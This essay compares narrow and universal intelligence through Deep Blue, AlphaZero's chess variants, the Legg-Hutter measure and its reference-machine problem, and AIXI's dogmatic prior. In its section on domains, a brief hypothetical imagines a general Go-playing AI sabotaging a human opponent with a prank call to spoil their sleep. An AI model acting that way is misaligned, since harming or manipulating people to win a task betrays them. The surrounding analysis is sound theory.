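# Universal and specialised intelligence, and whether narrow minds are fixed to one form of optimisation

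## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Researchers in artificial intelligence call a system narrow, or specialised, when it performs well in only a small set of tasks. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform a wide range of tasks, usually measured against humans. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the difference with animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but bees don't build dams and beavers can't learn to build hives, while a human who watches them can learn to do both. In the version in *General intelligence*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, the human also combines the two and imagines a huge dam braced on the inside with honeycomb.

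Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist behind the example, defines intelligence in short as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which is also the title of his blog post of October 2008. Optimisation here means steering events into a small set of preferred outcomes out of the very many possible ones. It is efficient when it uses few resources and cross-domain when it works in many different fields. LessWrong's *Intelligence* applies the definition to the 1997 match in which Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was the better optimiser at chess, but Kasparov would have won in almost any other domain, so by this definition he is the more intelligent of the two.

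A common claim, which goes well beyond this, is that a narrow mind can optimise in only one way, while a universal superintelligence could optimise in any way. No single text argues for it from start to finish, so the rough version that follows is pieced together from several writers.

1. Designers, or evolution, build a narrow system for one kind of problem.
2. The system can optimise only in the way they built into it.
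3. A universal mind can take up any form of optimisation.
4. So narrow and universal minds differ in kind, and not only in degree.

Hardly anyone disputes that narrow systems exist. Bostrom and Yudkowsky described the AI programs of their day as having "deliberately programmed competence only in a single, restricted domain", and the computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), called the machine unintelligent because it was narrow. Murray Campbell, who helped create Deep Blue, supports the claim that such a system is stuck with what its builders put in. He told AI Business, in *25 Years Ago Today* (2022), that even a small change to the rules of chess would make the team start over. The premise about universal minds has weaker and stronger forms. Yudkowsky's version is about the range of domains a mind can work in, while the physicist David Deutsch's is about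 goals, and says that a person can criticise and replace their goals but a narrow program cannot.

These writers disagree about the conclusion. François Chollet comes close to endorsing it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he argues that a general learner can work its way down to chess, but that there is "no clear path from the specific to the general". Bostrom and Yudkowsky call general AI a "qualitatively different class of problem", but they mean the problem of making a system safe in situations its engineers never foresaw. They say only that human intelligence is significantly more widely applicable than that of other animals. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says more directly that generality "admits of degrees". So Yudkowsky does not hold the claim in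 full, though his example suits it best.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that universal and specialised intelligence differ in kind. They argue that even the simplest thing that uses information to pursue a goal will succeed in some environments, and that no finite thing will succeed at every goal in every environment, so everything real falls somewhere in between. They also don't think the cases in between form a single line, because nobody has a non-arbitrary way to list all the goals and environments and weigh them against one another. This is a good argument against a sharp threshold, but it leaves open whether the gap between a bee and a human is so large that "in kind" is a forgivable way to describe it.

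### Agents, environments and rewards

Much of the disagreement comes from the words "one form of optimisation", which a few terms from machine learning help to define. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn it into a formal measure. An agent is anything that acts, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step, the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The agent's policy is the rule that maps everything it has seen so far to its next action.

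In chess, the environment is the board, the rules and the opponent. An action is a move, an observation is the position after the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends. Deep Blue's policy is the whole mapping its code and circuits compute from games in progress to next moves. Two machines could have the same policy but compute it in quite different ways.

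Legg and Hutter added a reward so that an agent could be given different goals without needing to understand language. An engineer can build a goal into an agent, but this limits the agent to that one goal. Telling the agent its goal in words would be more flexible, but it would require a command of language that even a dog or a cat lacks. Reward avoids both problems, much as treats do in animal training. The agent always tries to maximise reward, so in a narrow sense its goal never changes. But anything can trigger the reward, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle, and the agent has to learn what does. The same agent can therefore be described as having a single fixed goal or an open-ended range of goals.

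"Universal" also has an older meaning in computing, and the two are easily confused. A machine is Turing-complete, after the mathematician Alan Turing, if with enough time and memory it can run every program that any computer can run. An ordinary laptop qualifies, apart from its finite memory. Every procedure for optimising is a program, so a Turing-complete machine could run any of them if somebody supplied it, but the machine may be unable to find the program that a new problem calls for. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a chess machine that combined 480 special chess chips with a general-purpose, 30-processor IBM computer. Those processors could have run a payroll or a checkers program, but the chess player that they and the chips made up could not do payroll or play checkers.

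### One domain, one goal, one method

A system might be limited to one form of optimisation in where it optimises, in what it optimises, or in how.

A system's domain is the set of environments in which it is effective. LessWrong's entry on general intelligence illustrates this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo steers towards a winning position, but its plans consist entirely of legal Go moves. A general AI with the same goal could plan over far more of the world. It might work out that its opponent is human, that humans play worse after a bad night's sleep, and that a prank phone call would wake this one up.

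A system's goal is the quantity or outcome it optimises, and its method is the internal procedure it uses to do so. Tree search, gradient descent and table lookup are all methods. Tree search works through possible moves and replies several steps ahead. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside a model in small steps that reduce the error. Table lookup retrieves a stored answer.

The boundary between two domains is not always obvious. The LessWrong entry gives the example of an AI meant to drive blue cars but not red ones. The two tasks need nearly the same computation, so an engineer would have to add something to stop the AI from driving red cars too. Checkers and chess seem less alike, but how far apart they are depends on the system playing them. A chess player with the rules etched into a chip can be unable to play even a slight variant of the game.

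### When the rules of chess change

Deep Blue was such a player. Its chips generated moves with an eight-by-eight array of logic circuits, which Campbell and colleagues call "a silicon chessboard". The team could rewrite the software that ran the upper levels of the search, but the last few levels ran on the chips, where the general form of the search was fixed. If the rules changed so that pawns could also step sideways, the circuits could not generate that move, and the team would need a new chip. Kasparov could start playing within a minute of hearing the new rule, though no doubt worse than he usually did.

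There is some evidence on how grandmasters cope with a milder rule change. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) reports that Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first grandmaster match without castling in December 2019. A tournament in Chennai followed a month later, and 89% of its games had a winner. Banning castling is a small change for a chess player, since most games reach a point where neither side can castle anyway, but the grandmasters could play the new version without being redesigned.

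Sideways pawns change the domain and leave the goal alone. Another variant does the opposite. In ordinary chess the game is a draw by stalemate when the player to move has no legal move and is not in check. Tomašev and colleagues studied a version in which forcing stalemate wins. Until the game ends, every legal move is what it was before, and only the value of one kind of ending has changed. Deep Blue's move generator would need no alteration here. Its endgame databases would, because they stored a verdict for every position with five or fewer pieces, and some positions that used to be safe draws are now lost. The weights in its evaluation function, the formula that scores a position, were adjustable, so engineers could probably have retuned much of the rest. (Strictly, the formal theory counts the reward as part of the environment, so a new goal makes a new environment too. Domain and goal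 come apart only if one holds the moves and their consequences fixed and varies the reward.)

The method can vary while the rules stay the same. Deep Blue was a very narrow system, with a single domain and a single goal, yet it used several methods. It mostly searched, but it also had an opening book of about 4,000 positions, which grandmasters had compiled by hand. It used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games to give a bonus to moves that strong players had favoured. When one move's bonus was very large and the others' much smaller, the machine could play that move without searching. In simple endgames it looked up the result.

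AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, is nearly the opposite case. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move, which marks the moves worth examining, and an estimate of the final result between −1 and 1. Guided by these outputs, a tree search plays out many possible continuations, and the program chooses the move that the search visited most. The network learns from games the program plays against itself. Tomašev and colleagues trained it from scratch on ordinary chess and on nine variants, with the same settings and a million training steps each time. In every variant it regularly used the new moves the rules allowed, often several times in a game.

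It is harder to say how well AlphaZero played these variants, because they had no established players to measure it against. The team relied partly on the judgement of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, and assumed that the ten versions were of similar strength. The variants are also similar to each other, with the same board and the same pieces in the same starting places. But AlphaZero had already mastered Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by the same general method, so the result does not depend only on small changes to chess.

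Whether AlphaZero is narrow depends a good deal on whether "the system" means the trained network or the training procedure. Each training run produced a separate network for a single game, but the same procedure worked for all ten. A sceptic can fairly say that Kasparov adapts unaided, whereas somebody had to give AlphaZero the new rules and restart the training. That is still a much smaller change than Deep Blue would have needed, since its designers would have had to redesign it. When people call a narrow system "fixed", they may mean that it cannot change itself or that nobody else can easily change it, and the argument needs to specify which.

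### General, superhuman and universal

The other half of the claim concerns a "universal superintelligence", a term that combines universality and superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, treats the two separately. It uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This is a modest standard of generality, and it leaves open whether human intelligence is itself general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) denies that it is.

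Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. Genewein and colleagues mean at least a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo and the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

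Universal AI is the theoretical limit of intelligence across all computable environments, meaning every environment that a computer program could in principle simulate, with simpler ones given more weight. Hutter's AIXI, a mathematically ideal agent, defines this limit. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and real systems can only approach it from below.

A superintelligence therefore need not be universal. It has to excel at what people care about, and the computable environments include endless tasks that interest nobody. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest", and note that a hard restriction would invalidate many of the optimality guarantees for Universal AI. Even with those guarantees, a more specialised algorithm may outperform AIXI on a particular benchmark. As the set of tasks broadens, AIXI eventually does better, provided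 it has had the same training data.

The limits are tighter for minds that must fit inside the physical universe. The LessWrong entry describes a puzzle that anyone could set. The setter picks a long random string, runs it through a secure hash function (a scrambling procedure that nobody can feasibly reverse), publishes the output and asks for the original string. A trivial program that stores the string can answer at once, while a vastly more intelligent system without it would have to steal the answer or trick someone into revealing it.

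If "universal" keeps its formal meaning, there is a real gulf between narrow and universal minds, but only AIXI is on the universal side, and nothing that anyone could build would join it. Even a working superintelligence would count as narrow, along with Deep Blue and the beaver.

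## The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence

Measuring a chess machine and a more versatile mind on one scale requires deciding how much each environment counts. Legg and Hutter informally defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then replaced each loose term in that definition with mathematics, producing a formula that weights the environments.

### From the definition to the formula

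The agent and the environment take turns as in the chess example, except that every reward lies between 0 and 1. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up, wins a dollar for a right guess and gets nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are badly biased, a player who keeps count will notice and change the guess.

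The measure formalises "achieving goals" as the total reward that an agent can expect to collect, written V(π, μ) for agent π in environment μ. One problem is that the total depends on when one stops counting. An agent that earns 0.9 a turn almost from the start has about 90 after 100 turns. An agent that explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 a turn, has 36. After 1,000 turns, the explorer is ahead, with 936 to the other agent's 900 or so.

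Engineers usually deal with this by discounting, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. At a discount of 0.95 per turn, a reward of 0.7 that is ten turns away counts as about 0.42, and the agent hardly plans beyond twenty turns. Legg and Hutter objected that for any such horizon, some task requires looking further ahead. Looking five turns ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They instead admitted only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, however long the game lasts. This keeps V between 0 and 1 without requiring a choice of discount rate.

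Legg and Hutter took the "wide range" to be every computable environment that meets this condition. A smaller set would be easier to use but also easier to cheat. A computer could earn a respectable IQ score with one program for number sequences, another for shapes and a third for verbal analogies, and be almost useless outside the test. They left out uncomputable environments because no computer could run them and because most have no pattern for an agent to learn. Computable environments can still involve chance, since a short program can compute the odds of a fair coin toss even though no program can predict the result.

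There are infinitely many of these environments, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter gave more weight to the simpler ones. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent in an unknown environment faces the same problem, since many environments would have produced the history it has seen. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that rewards sensible guesses on average.

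A sensible guess can still go wrong. In another of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes one at a time and hands over each of the first twelve if the player says yes. Any intelligent player will also say yes to the thirteenth, but this time the questioner shoots the player. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said no and survived.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the weights. The objection has some force. An infinite sum needs unequal weights, but the informal definition doesn't require simple environments to get most of the weight, and the low scores of specialised systems depend heavily on that choice.

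Legg and Hutter measured simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, K. The complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a trillion random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can print them. The complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is likewise the length of the shortest program that describes it. Complexity is different from difficulty, since an environment with an intricate structure is still very easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

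Each environment then gets the weight 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. That is also the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin ten times, which later made a practical test possible. The complete formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, from whose theory Legg and Hutter derived the measure.

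### How the sample agents rank

Legg and Hutter ranked several agents by reasoning about how they would perform, since nobody can calculate the sums. An agent that acts at random scores very low, and only an agent trying to fail would score lower. The random agent collects some reward in environments that give every agent some reward, but it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern.

Deep Blue also scores very low. Its V for chess is close to the maximum, but encoding the rules of chess takes a fairly long program, so its success there has little weight. It gets little reward in nearly every other environment. Legg and Hutter still rank it above the random agent.

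But Deep Blue would score lower than a very crude learner. This agent keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action it tried after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best average, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but many environments, including most of the simple ones, have some regularity it can exploit using the table, and Deep Blue misses even trivial regularities there. Suppose chess takes 1,000 bits to describe. A perfect record at chess then adds 2^(−1000) to the score, while earning one hundredth of the reward in a single 10-bit environment adds about 0.00001, which is far more.

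The table learner has limits, and Legg and Hutter improved it in two steps. In one game the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, so the best policy is to alternate between up and down. The simple table cannot represent that policy because it ignores the last action, but a table that covers the last two turns can.

Both tables still fail on a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Over the first two turns, resting yields 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and sliding yields 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs. Legg and Hutter therefore rank the agent that looks ahead above the one with the longer memory, which they rank above the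 simple table.

This part of the ranking is a little less certain than it looks, because a bigger table takes longer to fill and the rewards in both of these games halve every turn, so most of the reward is gone before any table has much in it. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that more complex agents are usually hard to rank by theory alone. They did not know where a human would rank, but thought a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is built for human senses.

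### Changing the reference machine

All these rankings assume a reference machine, and K depends on which one is used. One universal machine can run programs written for another if it first reads a translator, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to any complexity. For this reason, Legg and Hutter call K "nearly independent" of the choice of machine. But the weights are exponential in K, so a difference of even a few bits can change them greatly.

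Suppose there are only three environments: a coin game, a maze and chess. On the original machine their complexities are 3, 5 and 10 bits, though real values would be much larger. A specialist earns 1 at chess and nothing elsewhere. A generalist earns 0.6 in the coin game, 0.5 in the maze and 0.1 at chess. The specialist's score is 1/1,024, or about 0.00098. The generalist's is 0.6/8 + 0.5/32 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.091, which is about 93 times as high.

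On a machine with chess built in, a two-bit code starts a game of chess, and every other program needs an eight-bit prefix. The coin game now has a complexity of 11 bits, the maze 13 and chess 2. This reverses the ranking of the two agents, although neither has changed.

| Reference machine | K, coin game | K, maze | K, chess | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.091 |
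| Chess built in | 11 | 13 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

No complexity has changed by more than 8 bits, but a change of 8 bits alters a weight by a factor of 256. Because the complexity of chess fell and that of the coin game rose, the weight of chess relative to the coin game has grown 65,536-fold. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) makes the same point about prediction in general, where guarantees survive a change of machine up to a constant, but the constant may be large because it grows exponentially with the length of the translator.

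Any agent's score can be manipulated through the choice of reference machine. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that for any environment and any margin of error, one can find a reference machine on which an agent's performance in that environment determines its total score to within that margin. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove two results about how much the choice of machine can change scores.

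One of them (their Corollary 14) concerns AIXI. If AIXI would begin by going left when using the original machine, we can choose a new machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where going left first means no reward ever again, and any other first move means full reward forever. If AIXI still reasons with the original machine, it scores almost 0 on the new one, although other agents score almost 1.

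The other result (Corollary 15) is that for any computable policy and any margin, there is a machine on which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum. A simple explanation uses an environment that gives full reward as long as the agent does exactly what the policy would do, and none after the first departure. If the policy is computable, so is this environment, and some machine gives it nearly all the weight. Leike and Hutter point out that on a suitable machine "do nothing" is almost the most intelligent policy. The same must be true of Deep Blue's policy. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

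### The search for a natural machine

One reply is that these machines are contrived, and that the measure should use a natural one. People would choose a machine that gives chess a very short program only if they wanted to favour chess. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the size of the reference machine. They expected that switching between simple machines would then make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, and they found that their sample agents ranked in a fairly stable order across natural choices of machine.

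It is hard to define "natural" without simply pointing to a favourite machine. The most ambitious attempt is Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), which is based on the idea that an unnatural computer should be hard for other computers to imitate. Müller models universal computers that imitate one another at random, with short translators more likely than long ones. If this process reached a stable distribution, the share of time spent at each computer would measure how natural it is, and an average over all computers, weighted by these shares, would not depend on any particular machine. Müller proved that no stable distribution exists for the set of all computers. Restricting the set helps in some cases, but then someone has to choose the restriction.

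The proposal to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine fails for a similar reason. As Leike and Hutter remark, it just moves the choice to the standard. Averaging over all universal machines does not remove the choice either. Young (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that such averages form exactly the same class of priors as the single machines do, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

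More modest proposals rule out some bad machines or settle for a convention. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) allows negative rewards and requires a machine on which every environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image, the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. On such a machine, an agent that ignores its rewards gains in one environment what it loses in the mirror image, and scores 0, so doing nothing can no longer score near the top. Deep Blue would also score 0 if treated as an agent that looks at the board and ignores the reward signal, because it would keep winning in the version of chess in which winning is punished. The condition is sensible, but many machines meet it.

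Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, observe that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a way to encode programs, and they think it is easier to argue for a natural code than for a natural machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal machine, much as people agree on a unit of length. This would make scores comparable but not necessarily correct. The problem is still open, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) reports that many see the choice of machine as a main challenge for the theory.

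The extreme results do not make every ranking arbitrary. Deep Blue ranks above the table learner only if someone builds chess, or something very like it, into the reference machine, and anyone who inspects the machine can see this. But the formula alone does not establish that the specialist is less intelligent. That conclusion also requires an independently justified judgement about which environments are simple.

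### From the formula to a test

Even with an agreed machine, no one could calculate the scores. To know K, one has to be sure that no shorter program does the same job, but some shorter programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which ones. Legg and Hutter saw this as a limit on tests, not a fault in the definition. Similarly, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, though they can only check for some regularities. If they defined randomness as passing a particular list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

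In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoided computing K by generating programs at random. Shorter programs come up more often, in proportion to their weights in the formula, so a plain average of the agent's rewards over the sampled programs approximates its score. Their reference machine was BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random numbers. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They also ran each program twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so that random behaviour would score zero.

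They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 turns per program, the agents ranked as expected, from worst to best: a random agent, one that learns only the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning (a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action), and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter runs because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn.

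The order of the agents stayed the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapped the order in which it reported observations and rewards. This is mild evidence that natural machines give similar rankings, but these were small changes to one language, and Legg and Veness call the result a single data point. None of the six agents was a specialist, so the test did not check the claim about Deep Blue. A chess program would almost certainly do badly, since a random BF program is very unlikely to implement chess.

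Another approach keeps a measure of complexity but makes it computable. Levin's Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a short program that runs for an enormous time no longer counts as simple. José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague introduced an early test of this kind, the C-test, in 1998. Test-takers give the next letter in a sequence. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12. Finding these complexities took a brute-force search, and according to Legg and Veness, a single 15-symbol program required running over two trillion others.

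*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) revived the C-test with language models as the reference machines. A program is an English prompt such as "the weekdays backwards, interleaved with the months". Its length in bits measures how improbable those words are under the model, given the start of the sequence. The running time is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes to work out the answer. If the model continues the sequence correctly without a prompt, only the running time counts. The measure deliberately includes human culture, which Legg and Hutter had wanted to keep out of the definition, although they allowed in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that a tester could take world knowledge into account when measuring complexity.

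Hernández-Orallo used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, as the reference machine, and gave the 51 usable sequences he obtained to twelve models. The models solved a sequence less often the harder it was by this measure, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Ten of the models were also rated on a separate index of capability, which had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on the sequences. The success rate of the strongest model, GPT-5.6-sol, fell below one in three at about 190 bits, and the hardest sequence was at 380 bits. A weak machine can therefore set and grade problems that much stronger ones mostly fail.

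This test also gives some direct evidence on how much the reference machine matters. When the models are ranked by the complexity at which their success falls to a third, GPT-5.6-sol comes first and Claude Opus 5 second whether the reference machine is Qwen3-14B or Phi-4, a model from another family. The same two small models come last in both rankings. Some models in between change places, with Claude Fable 5.1 moving from fifth to third and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from tenth to eighth. Part of that may be due to the sequences, since Phi-4 yielded only 38 usable ones. These changes are much smaller than the reversal in the worked example, though both reference machines learned from human text and so have a lot in common.

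The C-test and its new version are both limited because the person or machine taking them only has to predict, and nothing it does affects what comes next. It never has to explore, or give up a reward now for a larger one later, as the climber on the slide does. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as the next step.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which studies how much energy intelligence requires, makes the measure computable in the simplest way, by replacing the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. But someone has to choose the tasks and the weights, and Legg and Hutter introduced the infinite sum largely to avoid such choices.

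### What a low score means

On the Legg-Hutter measure, a narrow system is one with a low score, and no threshold separates specialised agents from universal ones. Genewein and colleagues therefore treat machine intelligence as a continuum running through human-level AI and superintelligence and ending at universal AI.

AIXI cannot be computed, but a policy defined by a finite table can score as close to AIXI as one likes. Leike and Hutter proved this for a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. The table stores AIXI's choices for a fixed number of initial turns, after which the policy can do anything. If the table covers enough turns, later rewards barely affect the score. Such a table would be far too big to build, and no general procedure could work out its entries. It is still a finite object, however, and its score differs from AIXI's only in degree.

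Even the smoothness of the scale depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe one that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. On that machine, no policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999. The theory therefore allows a sharp division between two kinds of mind, but here the division comes from a peculiar choice of machine, not from how the minds work.

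A low score can mean that a system is narrow or that it is bad at everything. In the worked example, the chess specialist plays superbly but scored only about 0.00098 on the original machine. An agent that earned less than 1% of the reward in the coin game, and nothing anywhere else, would score the same. Telling the two apart requires the separate values of V, which cannot be recovered from the sum.

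The measure also ignores how an agent works. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and argued that it would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter answer that if an agent succeeds across a huge range of environments, they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They also leave out computing resources, whereas Yudkowsky's definition requires efficiency. Legg and Hutter say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

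A score therefore cannot show how many methods a system has. The table learner applies the same simple procedure in every environment, yet scores higher than Deep Blue, which combined a search with an opening book and stored endgames.

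## How the universal agent AIXI chooses, and how its prior can fix its behaviour

AIXI gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, so if any agent can optimise in every way, it ought to be AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) defines it in a single equation that contains nothing specific to chess, language or any other subject.

### One equation for every problem

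Before each action, AIXI goes through four steps:

1. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, weighted by simplicity as in the Legg-Hutter measure. These starting weights are its prior.
2. It drops every program that would have produced something other than what it has seen so far.
3. For each plan it could follow until the end of its life, it adds up the rewards that each remaining program predicts, and averages the totals using the weights.
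4. It takes the action that begins the plan with the highest average.

At turn k of a life that lasts m turns, the equation is

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ_{q} 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where a is an action, o an observation, r a reward and ℓ(q) the length of program q in bits. The last sum runs over the programs that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. In words: choose the action with the highest expected total reward from now until turn m, assuming that each later action will also be the best one by then. Each possible future counts according to the combined weight of the programs that would produce both that future and everything seen so far.

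The maxima and sums alternate because AIXI will see the environment's response to each action before it chooses the next. A chess program's search has a similar form, but it assumes the opponent will make the best reply, whereas AIXI averages over possible replies. AIXI does not have to treat chance separately, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

For example, suppose AIXI faces a slot machine with two arms (a two-armed bandit) and knows that the left arm always pays 0.5. Only two programs for the right arm remain possible, a 3-bit program in which it always pays 0 and a 5-bit program in which it always pays 1. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%.

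With one turn left, the right arm yields 0.2 on average, so AIXI pulls the left arm, which yields 0.5. With ten turns left, staying on the left yields 5. Trying the right arm has a 20% chance of yielding 10 and an 80% chance of yielding 4.5, because AIXI would go back to the left arm after one wasted turn. The average is 5.6, so AIXI tries the right arm without being told to explore. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI explores when it expects the information to be useful and stops when it is certain enough.

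AIXI uses the same equation in every environment, but its behaviour depends on what it has seen. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. The robot would start with essentially no knowledge of our world, would have to learn to see and move, and would run out of battery without a teacher. Its later behaviour would depend heavily on its upbringing. It would probably seek death if its teachers convinced it that maximal reward follows death, and would avoid death if they convinced it that the reward would be minimal.

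AIXI's design casts doubt on the claim that a universal mind could optimise in any way. If "way" means method, AIXI has only one, a weighted search through possible futures. Its goal in the equation is always reward. Its flexibility is entirely in the policies it ends up following and the range of environments where they work.

### The dogmatic prior

The robot's teachers had to instil their belief about death, but Leike and Hutter proved that a prior can do something similar before AIXI has seen anything. For any computable policy, however foolish, and any small positive number ε, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's only optimal action is the one the policy prescribes (Theorem 7). This holds as long as AIXI has followed the policy so far and the policy's expected value, a discounted average reward between 0 and 1, is above ε. They call this the dogmatic prior, and it still gives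 some weight to every computable environment.

Leike and Hutter construct this prior by starting with an ordinary universal prior and adding extra weight to one special environment. While the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts. After the first action that departs from the policy, it gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The special environment gets a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior gets ε/2. As shares of the total, these are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

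An obedient agent never gets evidence that would change these shares, because both parts of the prior assign the same probabilities to its observations and rewards. The agent could tell them apart only by disobeying. But disobedience earns nothing in the special environment and at most 1 under the ordinary prior, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). This is less than ε, and obedience is worth more than ε by assumption.

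In the bandit, let the policy be "always pull the left arm", which pays 0.5, and let the right arm pay 0.9. With ε = 0.01, AIXI considers hell about 99% likely if it disobeys. Even if it were sure that the right arm would otherwise pay the maximum of 1 on every turn, it would expect only 0.0099 per turn from switching. The left arm looks about fifty times better, so AIXI keeps pulling it. After 1,000 pulls it has collected 500, while an agent that switched at the start would have 900, and its estimate of the risk from the right arm has not changed. It would try the right arm only if it came to expect almost nothing from the left.

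Leike and Hutter extend this to overall performance. Because AIXI discounts later rewards, only a limited number of turns matter much, and there are finitely many histories of that length. A small enough ε therefore keeps AIXI on the policy through all of them. By their Corollary 8, some universal prior then brings AIXI's expected reward arbitrarily close to the policy's in every environment, including uncomputable ones. For example, a version of AIXI could play chess almost exactly like Deep Blue and do about as badly as Deep Blue at everything else.

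Corollary 13 applies the same method to a policy that is nearly as bad as possible. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior has a Legg-Hutter score close to the minimum, even when an ordinary reference machine sets the weights for the score. It can also do worse than random guessing. If a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit and the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI averages 1/3 per turn, while random guessing averages 1/2.

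The reference machine for such a prior need not be very complicated, because the programs that translate between it and the original machine can be short. To run the original machine's programs, the dogmatic machine needs at most −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is seven bits for ε = 0.01. A translator in the other direction has to include the policy, but "always pull the left arm" is a very short program. Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, but a rule that only required short translators would have trouble excluding simple dogmas.

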